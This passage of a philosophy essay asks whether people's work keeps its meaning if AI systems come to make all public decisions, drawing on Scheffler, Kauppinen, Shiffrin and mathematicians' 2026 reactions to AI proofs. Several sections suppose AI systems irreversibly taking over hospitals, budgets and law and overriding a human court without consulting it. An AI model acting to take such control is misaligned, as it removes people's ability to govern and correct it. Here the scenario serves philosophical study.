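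Kauppinen's alternative is *Difference-Making Afterlifism*. On this view, many activities have less point if they have no realistic prospect of making a positive difference to future generations. Success isn't required, so cancer research that fails may still have been worth doing if it might well have worked. Depending on the activity, making a positive difference can mean benefiting later people, producing things they might appreciate, or keeping a tradition going. People can also make the difference collectively. A forgotten musician may still have helped to pass on the practice of making music.

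Kauppinen asks whether we can influence later people, whereas the shaping condition concerns their influence over what they inherit from us. In the judge's future, the first kind of influence can exist without the second. Suppose the AI systems keep her rule about searching homes, and her great-grandchildren have more privacy as a result. She has made a positive difference to their lives even though none of them could have changed the rule.

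She could fail Kauppinen's test in another way. He requires that the future depend on what people do now, and that this be no accident. The AI systems might work out the law of searches from scratch and arrive at the same rule even if she had never written anything. Her great-grandchildren would then have the protection she had worked for, but not because of her. That would be a real loss, but their powerlessness would not cause it, since a human parliament that ignored all the old cases could bring about the same loss.

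Kauppinen's view also counts against the flourishing condition, at least for some projects. A cure for cancer would help even people whose lives were shallow or dull, and it would be worth seeking for their sake. A researcher needs later people who not only exist but can benefit from the cure, though they need not lead value-laden lives.

### Attachment and contribution

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that a large part of the meaning in our lives plausibly consists in our attachment to humanity's flourishing, rather than in contributing to it. He takes Scheffler to be saying that this meaning depends crucially on contributing to the well-being of later people. His view also differs from that of the many commentators who have replied to Scheffler that doing good to oneself or to living loved ones would be enough.

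Attachment of this kind is familiar on a smaller scale. A woman who left her village sixty years ago may do nothing for it and still be glad when the school reopens and upset when the river floods. How the village is doing matters to her life, whether or not the villagers use anything she left behind.

If the judge's concern for the future is like this, she needs humanity to do well but doesn't need anyone to take up her work. Metz's view therefore favours the flourishing condition over the shaping condition. If meaning came from contributing, it would be natural to ask whether later people could change the contribution or only watch while AI systems managed it. That question doesn't arise if meaning comes from attachment. The judge could be satisfied by the prospect of healthy, affectionate and contented great-grandchildren, even if the AI systems had thrown out every ruling she wrote.

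But this would console her as a human being more than as a judge. She could be just as attached to humanity if she had been a dentist, so her attachment doesn't explain why fifteen years of work on the law of searches were worthwhile. She also might not be satisfied, because people usually want more for those they love than health and contentment. A mother whose grown son lives cheerfully under a guardian who decides everything important for him may well think that he is not flourishing. People sidelined by AI would be freer than the son, since they would make their own private choices. Still, Metz's view cannot settle the judge's case without an account of what flourishing includes.

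### Valuing what one cannot affect

The value-laden lives Scheffler describes contain "a full array of valued activities". To live like that, people must be able to value things, which on his account takes more than believing them valuable. Someone who values a thing is also open to a range of emotions about it, feels that those emotions are deserved, and is disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action. Scheffler adds that valuing something normally involves seeing reasons to try to preserve it.

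Suppose the judge's great-granddaughter has read the old rulings and values the rule that the police need a good reason to enter a home. She can believe the rule is good and be proud of the judge's part in making it. If the AI systems weaken it, she can be angry and feel that her anger is justified.

The difficulty is with reasons for action. If the systems announce that they will drop the rule next year, a person who valued it would normally see reason to bring a case, vote against the government or join a campaign. The great-granddaughter can do these things only as gestures. She can act effectively only in her private life, by knocking before going into her children's rooms, teaching them why the rule mattered and keeping a copy of the rulings.

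This may still be enough for her to count as valuing the rule. Scheffler described a disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons when the occasion arises, and a person can have a disposition she never gets to exercise, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. He also discussed death, when everyone loses the power to act for what they value. He thought this loss was part of what makes the prospect of death poignant. But mortals still make wills, take part in traditions, and hope, and he did not conclude that they fail to value things.

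The comparison with death is less comforting than it looks, though. The dying judge can hope that other people will act where she no longer can, but in a sidelined world nobody can act. The great-granddaughter also follows generations who could never do anything about the law, and the disposition to treat facts as reasons might not form in her at all. People presumably learn it partly by acting on facts and seeing what happens. A child who grows up where no argument has ever changed a law may come to feel about laws as people feel about the weather, and never ask what to do about them.

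The reason someone has nothing to do also matters. A visitor who loves a painting in a well-run museum doesn't need to protect it, because the guards do. She values it no less for this, and if the museum planned to burn it, she could protest and might be heard. As long as the AI systems take good care of the law, the great-granddaughter is in much the same position. The two differ only when something they value is in danger, because the great-granddaughter can do nothing about it.

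How fully sidelined people can value something therefore depends on what it is. They can value friends, children, gardens and music in every way that Scheffler lists, because there they can act on their reasons and change how things go. Johnston's list of ordinary joys includes eating, drinking, conversation, raising children, playing games and telling stories, and all of these remain. He also valued helping people in distress, and a sidelined person can still sit with a grieving friend. But he also valued trying to find a reasonable way of living together, which sidelined people can do in a household or a choir but not in a country. They can have beliefs and feelings about law, science and the economy, but they would be more like devoted spectators.

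Spectators of this kind still have values. Scheffler thought that a life without any values would scarcely be recognisable as human, and compared it to the life of what Frankfurt calls a "wanton", who acts on desires without ever evaluating them. Sidelined people evaluate their desires whenever they decide whom to marry or whether to forgive someone. Their lives are value-laden in Scheffler's sense if by "full array" he meant a rich variety of activities, but not if he meant every important kind of activity, including looking after common affairs. A sidelined humanity would probably meet Johnston's much weaker requirement that the future contain *some* value-laden lives.

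A carpenter may need nothing more from the future than people who will value a good table. Even if AI makes the decisions, those people can still choose a table, eat at it, mend it and leave it to a daughter. The judge counts on people who will value the law, but of all the things they value, the law is the one they could do least about. This makes the flourishing and shaping conditions hard to separate in her case, because it is hard for people to value a body of law as something in their care when they can do nothing for it.

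### How strongly the conditions can be stated

Johnston did not want to defend the claim that we need a certain sort of future, and thought we should hope it is false because of what it implies about the last people who will ever live. At a dinner party he had heard a mother say that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. The last human beings will have no children, so by her rule they will not flourish. Then their parents will not have flourished either, and the same goes for every earlier generation. Johnston called a requirement like this a *Ponzi condition*, after the fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. People can meet it only if humanity goes on for ever.

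The claim that nobody can lead a value-laden life unless some later people do has the same structure, and it has strange results for powerlessness as well as for extinction. Suppose that sidelined people could not lead value-laden lives, and that AI systems took over every decision for good in 2100. Then the last generation to govern itself would not have led value-laden lives either. The same would be true of the generation before it, and so on back to the jurists of ancient Rome and beyond.

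The existence condition does not lead to this result. If a generation's projects need nothing more than the existence of later people, only the last generation's projects fail. The shaping condition, in its simplest form, does not lead to it either. The last human beings could have effective influence over what they inherited, even if they had little time to use it, and that would be enough for their parents' projects. The result follows only if we add that a successor's work on a project must itself have meaning, and that it can get this meaning only from the meaningful work of a further successor.

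Kauppinen similarly says that, on his view, the second-to-last generation can still make a difference to the last, so some of its research and activism makes sense, even though the last generation cannot flourish as people now can at their best. Earlier generations have more successors and so do better. He also thinks that each activity has a *meaning horizon*, a number of generations after which additional ones add nothing to its point. Cancer research might have just as much point with 100 generations of future patients as with 101, and he writes that he would stay committed to what he does even if he learned that humanity will end in 3,000 years. He grants that the horizon alone does not solve Johnston's problem, because the last generation has nobody within its horizon.

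Johnston's own solution relies on self-standing goods, such as joy in food or company, which give the last generation's lives a worth of their own. He thought this refutes the claim that things matter only if humanity has a future, and also the claim that they matter only if that future is a flourishing one. Kauppinen sees something shallow and even desperate in living for the present alone, because it means giving up ordinary sources of significance that depend on later people. But the two positions can be combined if a life gets part of its worth from self-standing goods and part from what comes later.

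A formula makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. Let V(n) be the worth of the lives of generation n. The letter *a* stands for the part that comes from self-standing goods, and *b* for the fraction of the next generation's worth that counts towards the present one's:

V(n) = a + b × V(n+1)

Suppose that *a* is 6 and *b* is 0.4. The last generation has no successors, so its lives are worth 6. The lives of the generation before it are worth 6 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4, and those of the generation before that are worth 6 + 0.4 × 8.4, or 9.36. Further back, the value approaches a limit of 10. The last generation therefore loses 4 points out of 10 to the end of humanity, its grandparents' generation loses less than 1, and distant ancestors lose almost nothing. Now suppose that *a* is 0, as the mother at the dinner party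 in effect did. The last generation's lives are then worth nothing, and because each earlier generation's lives are worth 0.4 times the next generation's, no generation's lives are worth anything.

Anyone who defends the flourishing or the shaping condition should therefore apply it to particular projects and accept that meaning comes in degrees. They can argue that the judge's work would lose some of its meaning if no later person could help make the law, but not all of it, because her ruling still benefits a family whose home the police can't legally search tonight, whoever makes the law in 2100.

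## Projects that aim at results or at an audience

Scheffler's cancer researcher needs less from the future than the judge does. She needs somebody to find a cure and patients to take it and get better. Scheffler thought that much political activism resembles her work, as do many efforts to reform institutions, construct buildings or protect the environment, because they have a distant goal or help many people over a long time.

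If humanity survives and AI systems make the decisions, there is still time to find the cure and people to take it. A woman with a tumour has as much to gain from a good drug whether or not her vote counts. She can still choose whether to take it, because sidelined people run their private lives. She can't decide whether hospitals will stock it, but hardly any patient can do that now, and researchers already depend on regulators and health ministries they don't control. If the AI systems kept the drug from patients, the project would fail, as it would under a negligent ministry. The project needs whoever is in charge to choose well, whether or not they are human.

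The same goes for a sea wall or a cleaner river, but not for everything on Scheffler's list. Someone who campaigns for a fairer voting system wants people to use it to govern themselves, and if AI made the decisions, they could still vote but would not be governing.

Cancer research would therefore keep its meaning if humans lost their influence over decisions. A researcher might still lose heart in such a world, as many people would expect, but the most likely reason is that AI would have taken over her job, which is a different loss from the loss of influence.

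### A cure that arrives without her

Suppose the researcher's group would find a treatment in year 30 and the best rival group would find it in year 35. Each year of use saves one million life-years, where a life-year is one more year of life for one person. Without her group, patients would wait five years longer, so her group saves five million life-years.

Now suppose that an AI system finds the same treatment in year 12, whatever her group does. Patients get it 18 years sooner than she could have provided it, and they gain 18 million life-years. Her group adds nothing to that gain. It could still contribute by helping the AI. If the system would have taken until year 14 without the group's published data, the data add two million life-years.

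| Who finds the treatment | Year | Patients' gain compared with year 30 | Her group's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her group | 30 | none | 5 million life-years |
| AI, whatever her group does | 12 | 18 million life-years | none |
| AI, which would have needed until year 14 without her group's data | 12 | 18 million life-years | 2 million life-years |
| A faster human laboratory, whatever her group does | 12 | 18 million life-years | none |

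The human laboratory in the last row makes her exactly as redundant as the AI does, and nobody would say that it deprived later people of a say in anything, so her redundancy doesn't come from people losing control over decisions. She would be redundant even if a parliament kept full power to switch off the AI that discovers drugs. AI systems might instead decide every law and research grant but leave the laboratory work to people. Her work would then still add five million life-years, even though humans would no longer decide anything.

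Some real cases resemble the row in which her data help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the parties dispute who did what but agree that all the work built on an approach pioneered by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

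Help of this kind can tempt researchers to hide their work. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. In the cancer example, if a group hid its data to stay in the race, the AI would still win, but patients would lose two million life-years.

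These sums count only the difference that the group makes, and that can't be all that matters. Suppose two groups find the treatment in the same month of year 30. Neither makes a difference, because the other would have found it anyway, but it would be odd to tell both that their work was pointless when between them they had found the treatment. Each group can at least say that it found the treatment, which the researcher can't say once the AI has found it in year 12.

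### How researchers describe their own part

Mathematicians have already had to face something like this. In 2026 AI systems proved one famous conjecture after another, when human governments could still regulate them. Mathematicians' comments are therefore evidence of how people react when AI can do their work while humans still govern, but these comments can't show how anyone would react if later generations had no say in decisions.

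In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes recurring fits of dread at the thought that machines will do all the work anyone needs. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. Discoveries are scarce, since nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott, for example, was devastated to reach the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen.

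But Lederman came to think that being first doesn't matter in itself. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he was still the one who relieved an enormous amount of human suffering.

This is less comforting for the cancer researcher than it sounds. Lederman's alien did nothing for human patients, so Fleming still saved all those lives. But the AI that finds the cancer treatment in year 12 also gets it to the patients, so the researcher, unlike Fleming, doesn't save their lives.

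Lederman treats that loss separately as a loss of *service*, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He considers service good in itself and agrees that a world without needed work would have lost something, but he denies that it would be worse on balance. He thinks it would be a strange sort of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it took away your chance to be a hero. That seems right about the researcher, who could hardly wish that the treatment had been delayed until year 30.

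He still expects to grieve, and thinks it reasonable. He compares the loss to that of the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. Those dialects have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. The old people there are sorry to see the dialects go but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Like the family in Timmerman's example who never saw the Louvre, they can lament a loss without thinking things have turned out worse overall.

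By November 2026 some researchers were writing about their own redundancy. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, once spent about two years on the problem. He quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They had checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

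Aaronson's posts mix awe and mourning. In September he wrote that he expected to prove any future theorems for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to. Two months later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was amazed that questions from the 1960s were being answered after decades of clues arriving slowly. He had to remind himself that a result by Yupan Liu, which would have been among the best of 2025 in its field, had happened at all. He didn't mind whether readers resented the companies behind this for "bulldozing our garden" or thanked them for the wider view, so long as they admitted that it was happening.

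Aaronson was also pleased when AI proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) joked that people should listen to him more, since his prediction had been right. He had the answer he cared about, even though he hadn't found the proof himself, much like a cancer researcher who sees patients recover on somebody else's drug.

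Moshkovitz had more at stake. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that she had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and that their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had proved it first. She could at least feel vindicated, since many colleagues had doubted the conjecture. She found the paper full of "alien craziness" and impossible to read without AI help, and she suspected that a more natural proof was still to be found. She could also imagine mathematics becoming heavenly for people with creative ideas, because AI would help them check those ideas and carry them out.

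Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using language models for almost every part of his research, yet he sounds busier than before. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem, but he finds that the models still need a lot of supervision. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake, then reads it critically himself. The models have also got him started on ideas that he had put off for years. However, he was writing just before OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and better models may need less supervision.

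These few people chose to write in public, and they work in fields without patients. They also lose something different from what the cancer researcher loses. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) says that nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan says that he enjoys discovering an idea for himself even when it is already known, and that finding something new brings extra happiness. AI threatens the happiness of finding something new more than the enjoyment of discovering an idea for oneself. A cancer researcher may love her work too, but few people would think her enjoyment justified more trials for a drug that patients already had.

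### Readers whose verdict changes nothing

Khanna and his colleagues simplified their proof for the people who would read it. Much other work is meant for readers, listeners or viewers from the start. Scheffler asked whether artists and scholars would carry on if their future audience was about to disappear, and answered only "perhaps". He didn't say what an audience has to do to receive a work, and in a future where AI makes the decisions, whether such work keeps its meaning depends a good deal on that.

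If a woman writes a long comic novel about a failing seaside hotel, a man in 2150 may enjoy it, laughing aloud as he reads it on a train. Others may judge it. His reading group may decide that the ending is a cheat, and a critic may call the book overrated. Sometimes these judgements have consequences, such as teachers dropping the novel, libraries no longer keeping it, and young novelists copying its tricks or taking care to avoid them.

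Readers who no longer make the decisions can still enjoy the novel, and they can judge it because their mental abilities are intact. But AI systems will decide what schools teach and what public archives keep, and readers' opinions cannot force them to decide otherwise.

Even so, readers keep some influence in private. A man who loves the novel can lend it to a friend and read it aloud to his children, and a young writer can imitate it without anyone's approval. Because a novel can shape other novels through such private choices alone, the novelist is much better placed than the judge, whose rulings can shape later rulings only if there are courts with the power to make them.

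She loses her readers' say in the book's public fate, and how much this matters depends partly on how the AI systems choose. A novel still in print after a century has usually survived because some people in each generation thought it worth the expense, so its survival is a compliment. If AI systems keep every book, survival is no compliment, though she could still take one from the man on the train. If they keep only the books readers love, survival is a compliment again, even though readers could not have made the systems keep them.

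Expert audiences are more fragile, though chess gives some grounds for hope. Lederman points out that the game is more popular than ever, more than twenty years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Chess players still judge one another's moves with great skill, and nothing outside the game depends on their verdicts. One of the essay's readers replied that computers had made the world championship duller, because so much of it now depends on technical preparation.

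There is more reason to worry about mathematics. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, takes up 17.4 million lines of computer code. Pagel (2026) adds in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read the code, and that a human-readable version would run past 250,000 pages. A computer program has checked the proof, so the result is secure even if nobody reads it, but people who write mathematics for other mathematicians need readers.

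Sadhukhan fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them. The mathematician Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sees a chance of human expertise in mathematics being "totally lost". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, warns students and professors at Berkeley that the profession some of them are about to enter might not exist. If students choose other careers as a result, a mathematician writing for expert readers in 2150 may have none, even if humanity survives in good health.

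That would be a serious loss, but it could happen even with humans still making the decisions, if AI made their work redundant. Few people will spend ten years learning to follow difficult proofs if nobody needs them to. Novelists have less to fear, because their readers need much less training to understand their work.

### Whether later people can make a work succeed

Philosophers asked how present work depends on later people well before Scheffler's lectures. In a review essay that shares the title of Scheffler's book, *Death and the Afterlife*, Davidson (2015) notes that similar thought experiments had been familiar in environmental ethics for more than three decades. The environmental philosopher John O'Neill argued in 1993 that later generations can make our work succeed or fail. If so, later people can benefit or harm us after we die, and it matters here whether they need effective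 influence to do so.

A comic novel is meant to make people laugh, and it succeeds when they do, even if they have no power. Readers without power can also make it fail. Suppose the AI systems admire the novel and put it in every school, but every child for a hundred years finds it tedious. It has failed as a comic novel, even though it has stayed in print and teachers have kept using it.

Suppose the novelist also hopes to have written a great book, and later critics say that she did. If the book was great all along, their verdict is evidence of her success but doesn't make her succeed. The critics would have a bigger part in O'Neill's argument only if lasting recognition were part of success itself, as it may well be for what some authors hope to achieve. Recognition takes informed judgement, and people can give it without having any power over a syllabus.

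Other works are meant to get something started, and they succeed only if somebody acts on them. A poet may publish a manifesto for a new kind of verse, a teacher may write a textbook, and a physicist may propose a theory mainly for the research it would open up. The manifesto might succeed if people privately wrote the kind of verse it called for. The textbook needs schools to adopt it, and sidelined teachers could not make them do so, even if they thought it the best ever written. AI systems might do very fruitful research with the physicist's theory, but then later people would not be the ones who had made it succeed.

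O'Neill's claim therefore holds for sidelined people in much of art and entertainment, but fails for work that needs a place in schools, laboratories or courts. Even in art, these people would share the power with the AI systems, since a novel that disappeared from every library might never reach the readers who would have loved it.

### Anti-meaning

At worst, redundancy leaves a person's work with no effect. Nyholm discusses something worse, which he calls *anti-meaning*. It is the opposite of meaning, not just its absence, as misery is the opposite of happiness. He quotes Metz's example of a life spent on things like killing one's spouse for the insurance money or blowing up the Sphinx for fun. The philosopher Iddo Landau compares such lives to negative numbers.

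Scheffler's two disasters are nobody's fault. Nyholm argues that if people living now bring about a bad future themselves, their work may become partly anti-meaningful. He applies this to people who develop powerful AI, whose work might be meaningful in the short term because of the good it could do, but anti-meaningful in the long run if the technology leads to disaster.

An engineer might help build the system that finds the cancer treatment in year 12. The system might work so well that governments give its successors control of the hospitals, then the budget and finally the law, and can't take any of it back. Patients would still gain the 18 million life-years, but their descendants would have no say in how their societies are run.

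For her work to be anti-meaningful on this account, she must have harmed those descendants. Besides extinction, Nyholm considers harm that makes later lives very unpleasant, risky, or "bad in other highly significant ways". Sidelined people live pleasantly and safely, so only the last of these could apply to the engineer's work. The idea of anti-meaning doesn't determine whether powerlessness is bad enough to qualify. If it is, the same years of work would have given her life meaning by saving patients and taken some away by disempowering their grandchildren.

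The engineer might protest that she only wanted to cure people. Nyholm thinks this shows that she is a good person but doesn't preserve the meaning of her work, which depends on how things turn out. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whom he also discusses, tie meaning to the effects a person *intentionally* produces. On their view the engineer has a better defence, since the loss of self-government was a side effect. That defence is weaker than usual in the sidelined case, though, because everyone knows what is coming.

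Her other defence is that she was replaceable. Thousands of engineers worked on these systems, and if she had resigned, someone else would have done her work and people born later would have lost their influence on the same day. Judged by the difference she made, she did no harm, but by that measure the cancer researcher whom the AI beat to the treatment did no good either. Anyone who thinks the researcher's work came to nothing *because* it made no difference should excuse the engineer for the same reason.

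Most people would hesitate to do that. It seems Nyholm would too, since he thinks ordinary people can bring some anti-meaning into their lives by taking part in practices that damage the climate, even though one person's long shower changes nothing. If taking part in something harmful counts even when one's own share makes no difference, taking part in something good should count too. The researcher could then say she was part of the long human effort against cancer, especially if the AI learned from papers like hers.

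The judge can't take quite the same comfort. Systems that settle the law would presumably learn it from rulings like hers. The more carefully she and her colleagues had reasoned, the easier a parliament might find it to hand the courts over to those systems, so she would also have contributed to that decision without meaning to.

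## Traditions and institutions that people keep but no longer govern

A parliament could hand the courts over to AI systems and still keep the building, the robes and the hearings. The great-granddaughter of one of today's judges could sit in the same seat, but whether she would be that judge's successor depends on what it takes to keep a tradition going.

### Heirs and custodians

Scheffler describes traditions as practices whose "organizing purpose" is to preserve what people value so that it outlasts any one person or generation. Someone who joins a tradition adds her efforts to those of many others and can expect somebody to take over from her. She can also think of later people as sharing her values, and of herself as looking after values that will one day be theirs.

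Scheffler worked out much of this in an earlier essay, "The Normativity of Tradition". God and the Good Life's *Scheffler: Find Meaning in Tradition*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, reprints long passages from it. He describes a member of a tradition as both an heir and a custodian, part of a "custodial chain" that runs back to people who died long before her. He thinks a place in this chain gives a life an importance it would not otherwise have.

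He explains part of the appeal with the example of a man who orders the same coffee in the same café every morning. People can't go back to a moment the way they can go back to a house, so he calls them "homeless in time", and a routine gives them something a little like a home. A tradition does this on a larger scale, since a woman who lights candles on a Friday evening is doing what others did before she was born and will do after she dies.

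All of this could survive if AI made the decisions. Scheffler lists a dozen possible reasons to follow a tradition, and several of them require no power over anyone. The great-granddaughter could continue the hearings out of loyalty to the judge, or because she feels that the court's values are her own.

But the people in Scheffler's chain have undertaken to extend their values as well as preserve them. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, says that the legitimate way to preserve a culture is to extend its inherited practices and ideals creatively. On that view, keeping a tradition takes more than storing its objects. Violin playing, for example, lasts only if people play, teach and sometimes play in ways their teachers dislike.

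### What custodians do

The easiest part of custody is remembering, which sidelined people can do as well as anyone, perhaps with help from AI systems.

Sidelined people can also perform most of the traditions they remember, such as singing a mass or marching on an anniversary. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, points out that Scheffler sees the members of a tradition as collaborators who recognise one another as such by taking part in public rites and ceremonies. But some performances are supposed to have an effect. A judge who sentences a man to prison, for example, has only said the words if he is then allowed to go home.

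According to Mosaic's *A Philosophical Basis for Following Religious Tradition* (2016), knowing a tradition's rules from the outside isn't enough to apply them faithfully to new situations. Only people who live the community's way of life, and feel deeply what it is about, can do that. If this is right, an AI system that had memorised every ruling might still be an outsider, and sidelined people would still have the work of interpreting their tradition. But Mosaic adds that the community decides who counts as an authoritative interpreter, so a later generation might decide that AI systems qualify.

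If AI made the decisions, whether people could still revise a tradition would depend on whose conduct it regulates. A choir could still drop a hymn, and a congregation could let women lead its prayers, because these traditions regulate only the group's own members. But the law of searches that a judge works on today regulates the police. By her great-granddaughter's time, the police would follow whatever law the AI systems set, so people could no longer revise it.

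Custodians also defend a tradition against its rivals. Sidelined people can defend it against rival ideas by arguing with their neighbours and bringing up their children in the old ways, but they can do nothing against a rival that decides the law. *Tradition in Organizations*, a survey of management research, recommends studying how traditions last and change by looking at their custodians' perspectives, interests and power. Sidelined custodians would still have perspectives and interests, but they would have no power outside private life.

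People can do a lot to maintain a tradition without political power. After the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70, rabbis kept developing Jewish law for centuries without a state of their own. Their rulings about food, marriage and rest changed what families did, because the families chose to follow them. The rabbis also studied the laws of Temple sacrifice, which nobody could carry out any more. But many of them expected the Temple to be rebuilt one day, whereas the great-granddaughter has no such expectation about her court.

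Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways livelier than ever, with more elaborate traditional art, wider sharing of knowledge and closer ties between tribes, yet are marginal within modern states. They suggest that human culture as a whole might likewise become marginal as AI takes over, even if it stays lively in some ways. The example supports the hope that art and custom can thrive among people with little influence over the society around them. But Indigenous people can vote and sue, and many of their nations have their own governments and courts, so they have far more influence than people would have if AI made the decisions.

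If AI made the decisions, people could still carry on a tradition that governs its own members' conduct, but not one, such as the law of searches, that is meant to govern someone more powerful than they are.

### Preserving things or preserving valuing

Scheffler's lectures closely connect valuing something with wanting it to last. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin questioned how much this explains in "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", a comment published with the lectures. *Kolodny, Niko – That I should Die and Others Live* (2014), a set of reading notes that also covers her comment, reports that she broadly accepts the afterlife conjecture but points out that some valuable things need to end, including our own lives. Values also change, and watching an old value give way to a new one can be hard, but it is not dispiriting in the way that doomsday is. She thinks people would despair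 at doomsday because it would destroy valuable things for no reason or for bad reasons, and would end the whole human practice of valuing things and acting on reasons.

The two explanations have different consequences for the judge. If she wants to preserve the things she values, AI systems could be ideal curators, and it wouldn't matter that her great-granddaughter had no say. They might keep her rule about home searches for a thousand years, whereas a human parliament might have dropped it in a panic after a bombing.

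If what matters is that valuing and acting on reasons continue, it is not enough for a rule to be kept well. It also matters whether whoever keeps it values anything. Shiffrin would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us that "appreciated what we valued and why". Perhaps AI systems could do the same. If they keep the rule because they understand why people need to be safe from intrusion at home, the practice of acting on reasons continues in public life, though humans no longer carry it on there. If they produce good rulings without valuing anything, that practice has ended in public life, even though people survive. So on Shiffrin's account, the judge needs to know something about the AI systems' minds, which she would not need to know if she only wanted her rule preserved.

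Shiffrin's idea also has a stricter reading, on which the practice may be worth continuing only if those who value things can act on their *own* reasons. If so, even the wisest AI system would not be enough, because the great-granddaughter's reasons would still have no effect outside her private life.

In his replies to the commentators, Scheffler qualified his view that humanity's survival matters even if its values change. He allowed that things might be different if we expected our successors and their values to be utterly depraved. This extreme exception doesn't cover sidelined people, who may share all the judge's values, and nothing in his reply requires later people to decide anything. But given his doubts about nonhuman successors, he would presumably take less comfort than Shiffrin in an AI system that valued the law.

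Shiffrin also imagines that aliens created us very recently and planted evidence of a long human history that never happened. She thinks discovering this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that humanity had no future. If she is right, people care more about being custodians of a tradition than about being its heirs, and a court that kept its history but lost its power to shape the law would have kept the less important part.

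### A court that goes on sitting

In the spring of 2150, three judges hear a case about a device that can count the people in a room through a closed front door. The police used it on a family's flat without any particular suspicion. The old rule is that the police need a good reason to enter a home, and the lawyers argue about whether using the device counts as entering. Two judges decide that it does, and the third writes a dissent. A clerk prints both opinions and adds them to the volumes in the library.

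The AI systems had decided the day before to allow the device in emergencies, and they had told the family. They did not consult the court, which had no power to change the result.

Much of the tradition survives in that courtroom. The judges have taken a rule from their predecessors and worked out what it means for a machine that nobody had imagined, as the judge hoped later courts would. Scheffler mentions projects that simply take up an option a tradition makes available and make sense only within that tradition. Writing a dissent is one such project, and the third judge may have done it well.

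But the family must live with the AI systems' decision, so nobody will learn whether the court's would have worked. In an ordinary court, people harmed by a bad ruling appeal, lawyers complain, and a later bench may admit the mistake. The court of 2150 bases each opinion on earlier ones that were never applied. Its judges may be as conscientious as ever, but they have lost one of the main reasons to be careful, because their errors no longer harm anyone. After fifty years, their reports may describe a different legal system from the one in force, and lawyers advising clients will have no reason to read them.

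Scheffler argues that one reason to follow a tradition is that it holds more experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime. Kumar replies that people keep facing situations unlike any in the past, so old experience is useful only if it helps them judge new situations. He takes this to suggest that people value such experience as a means to good judgment, and that Scheffler has not shown why it would be rational to value it for its own sake. The court still applies its experience to new cases, but its judgments no longer guide what anyone does.

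If the law of searches is only a means of keeping people safe in their homes, this may be no loss, since the AI systems keep them safe. But the law may also be valuable because people work out together how the police may treat them, and no AI system can do that for them. Most lawyers would probably say that both matter. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, traditionalists in constitutional law want to connect legal practices across past, present and future. They trust enduring practices partly because these have structured the shared life of earlier people and their own. The court of 2150 is still connected to the past, but it no longer structures anyone's life.

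Law students find it useful to argue invented cases in mock courts, or moots, because they may later appear in real ones. The sittings of 2150 are like moots with no real court to prepare for. This makes them similar to Scheffler's example of Monopoly, except that privacy, unlike a toy hotel, matters a great deal outside the game. The judges are right that privacy is important, but they have no power to affect it.

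It would not help much if the AI systems usually agreed with the court. Suppose they reach the same result in 95 cases out of 100. A child in the back of a car may turn a toy steering wheel the right way at nearly every bend, but the car would have turned anyway. Whether the court has any influence depends on the other five cases, and in those the AI systems' decision stands.

The court could recover some real authority on a smaller scale. For example, two neighbours who disagree about a wall could promise to accept its decision. The case would then have a winner and a loser, and the court would have a reason to correct its mistakes. But the judge's own subject is the power of the police, which neighbours can't settle between themselves.

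The AI systems might instead read the court's opinions and sometimes change their decisions in response. The judges would then have influence even without a vote, because a good argument from them could alter the law. People would not be completely sidelined, as they would be if the systems ignored the opinions.

### The comparison with a ceremonial monarchy

An institution can keep its ceremonies and people's affection for centuries after losing its power. The British monarch still gives formal assent to every law that Parliament passes, and no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. Crowds still turn out for coronations. So people might still attend the court of 2150, and its judges might not feel ridiculous.

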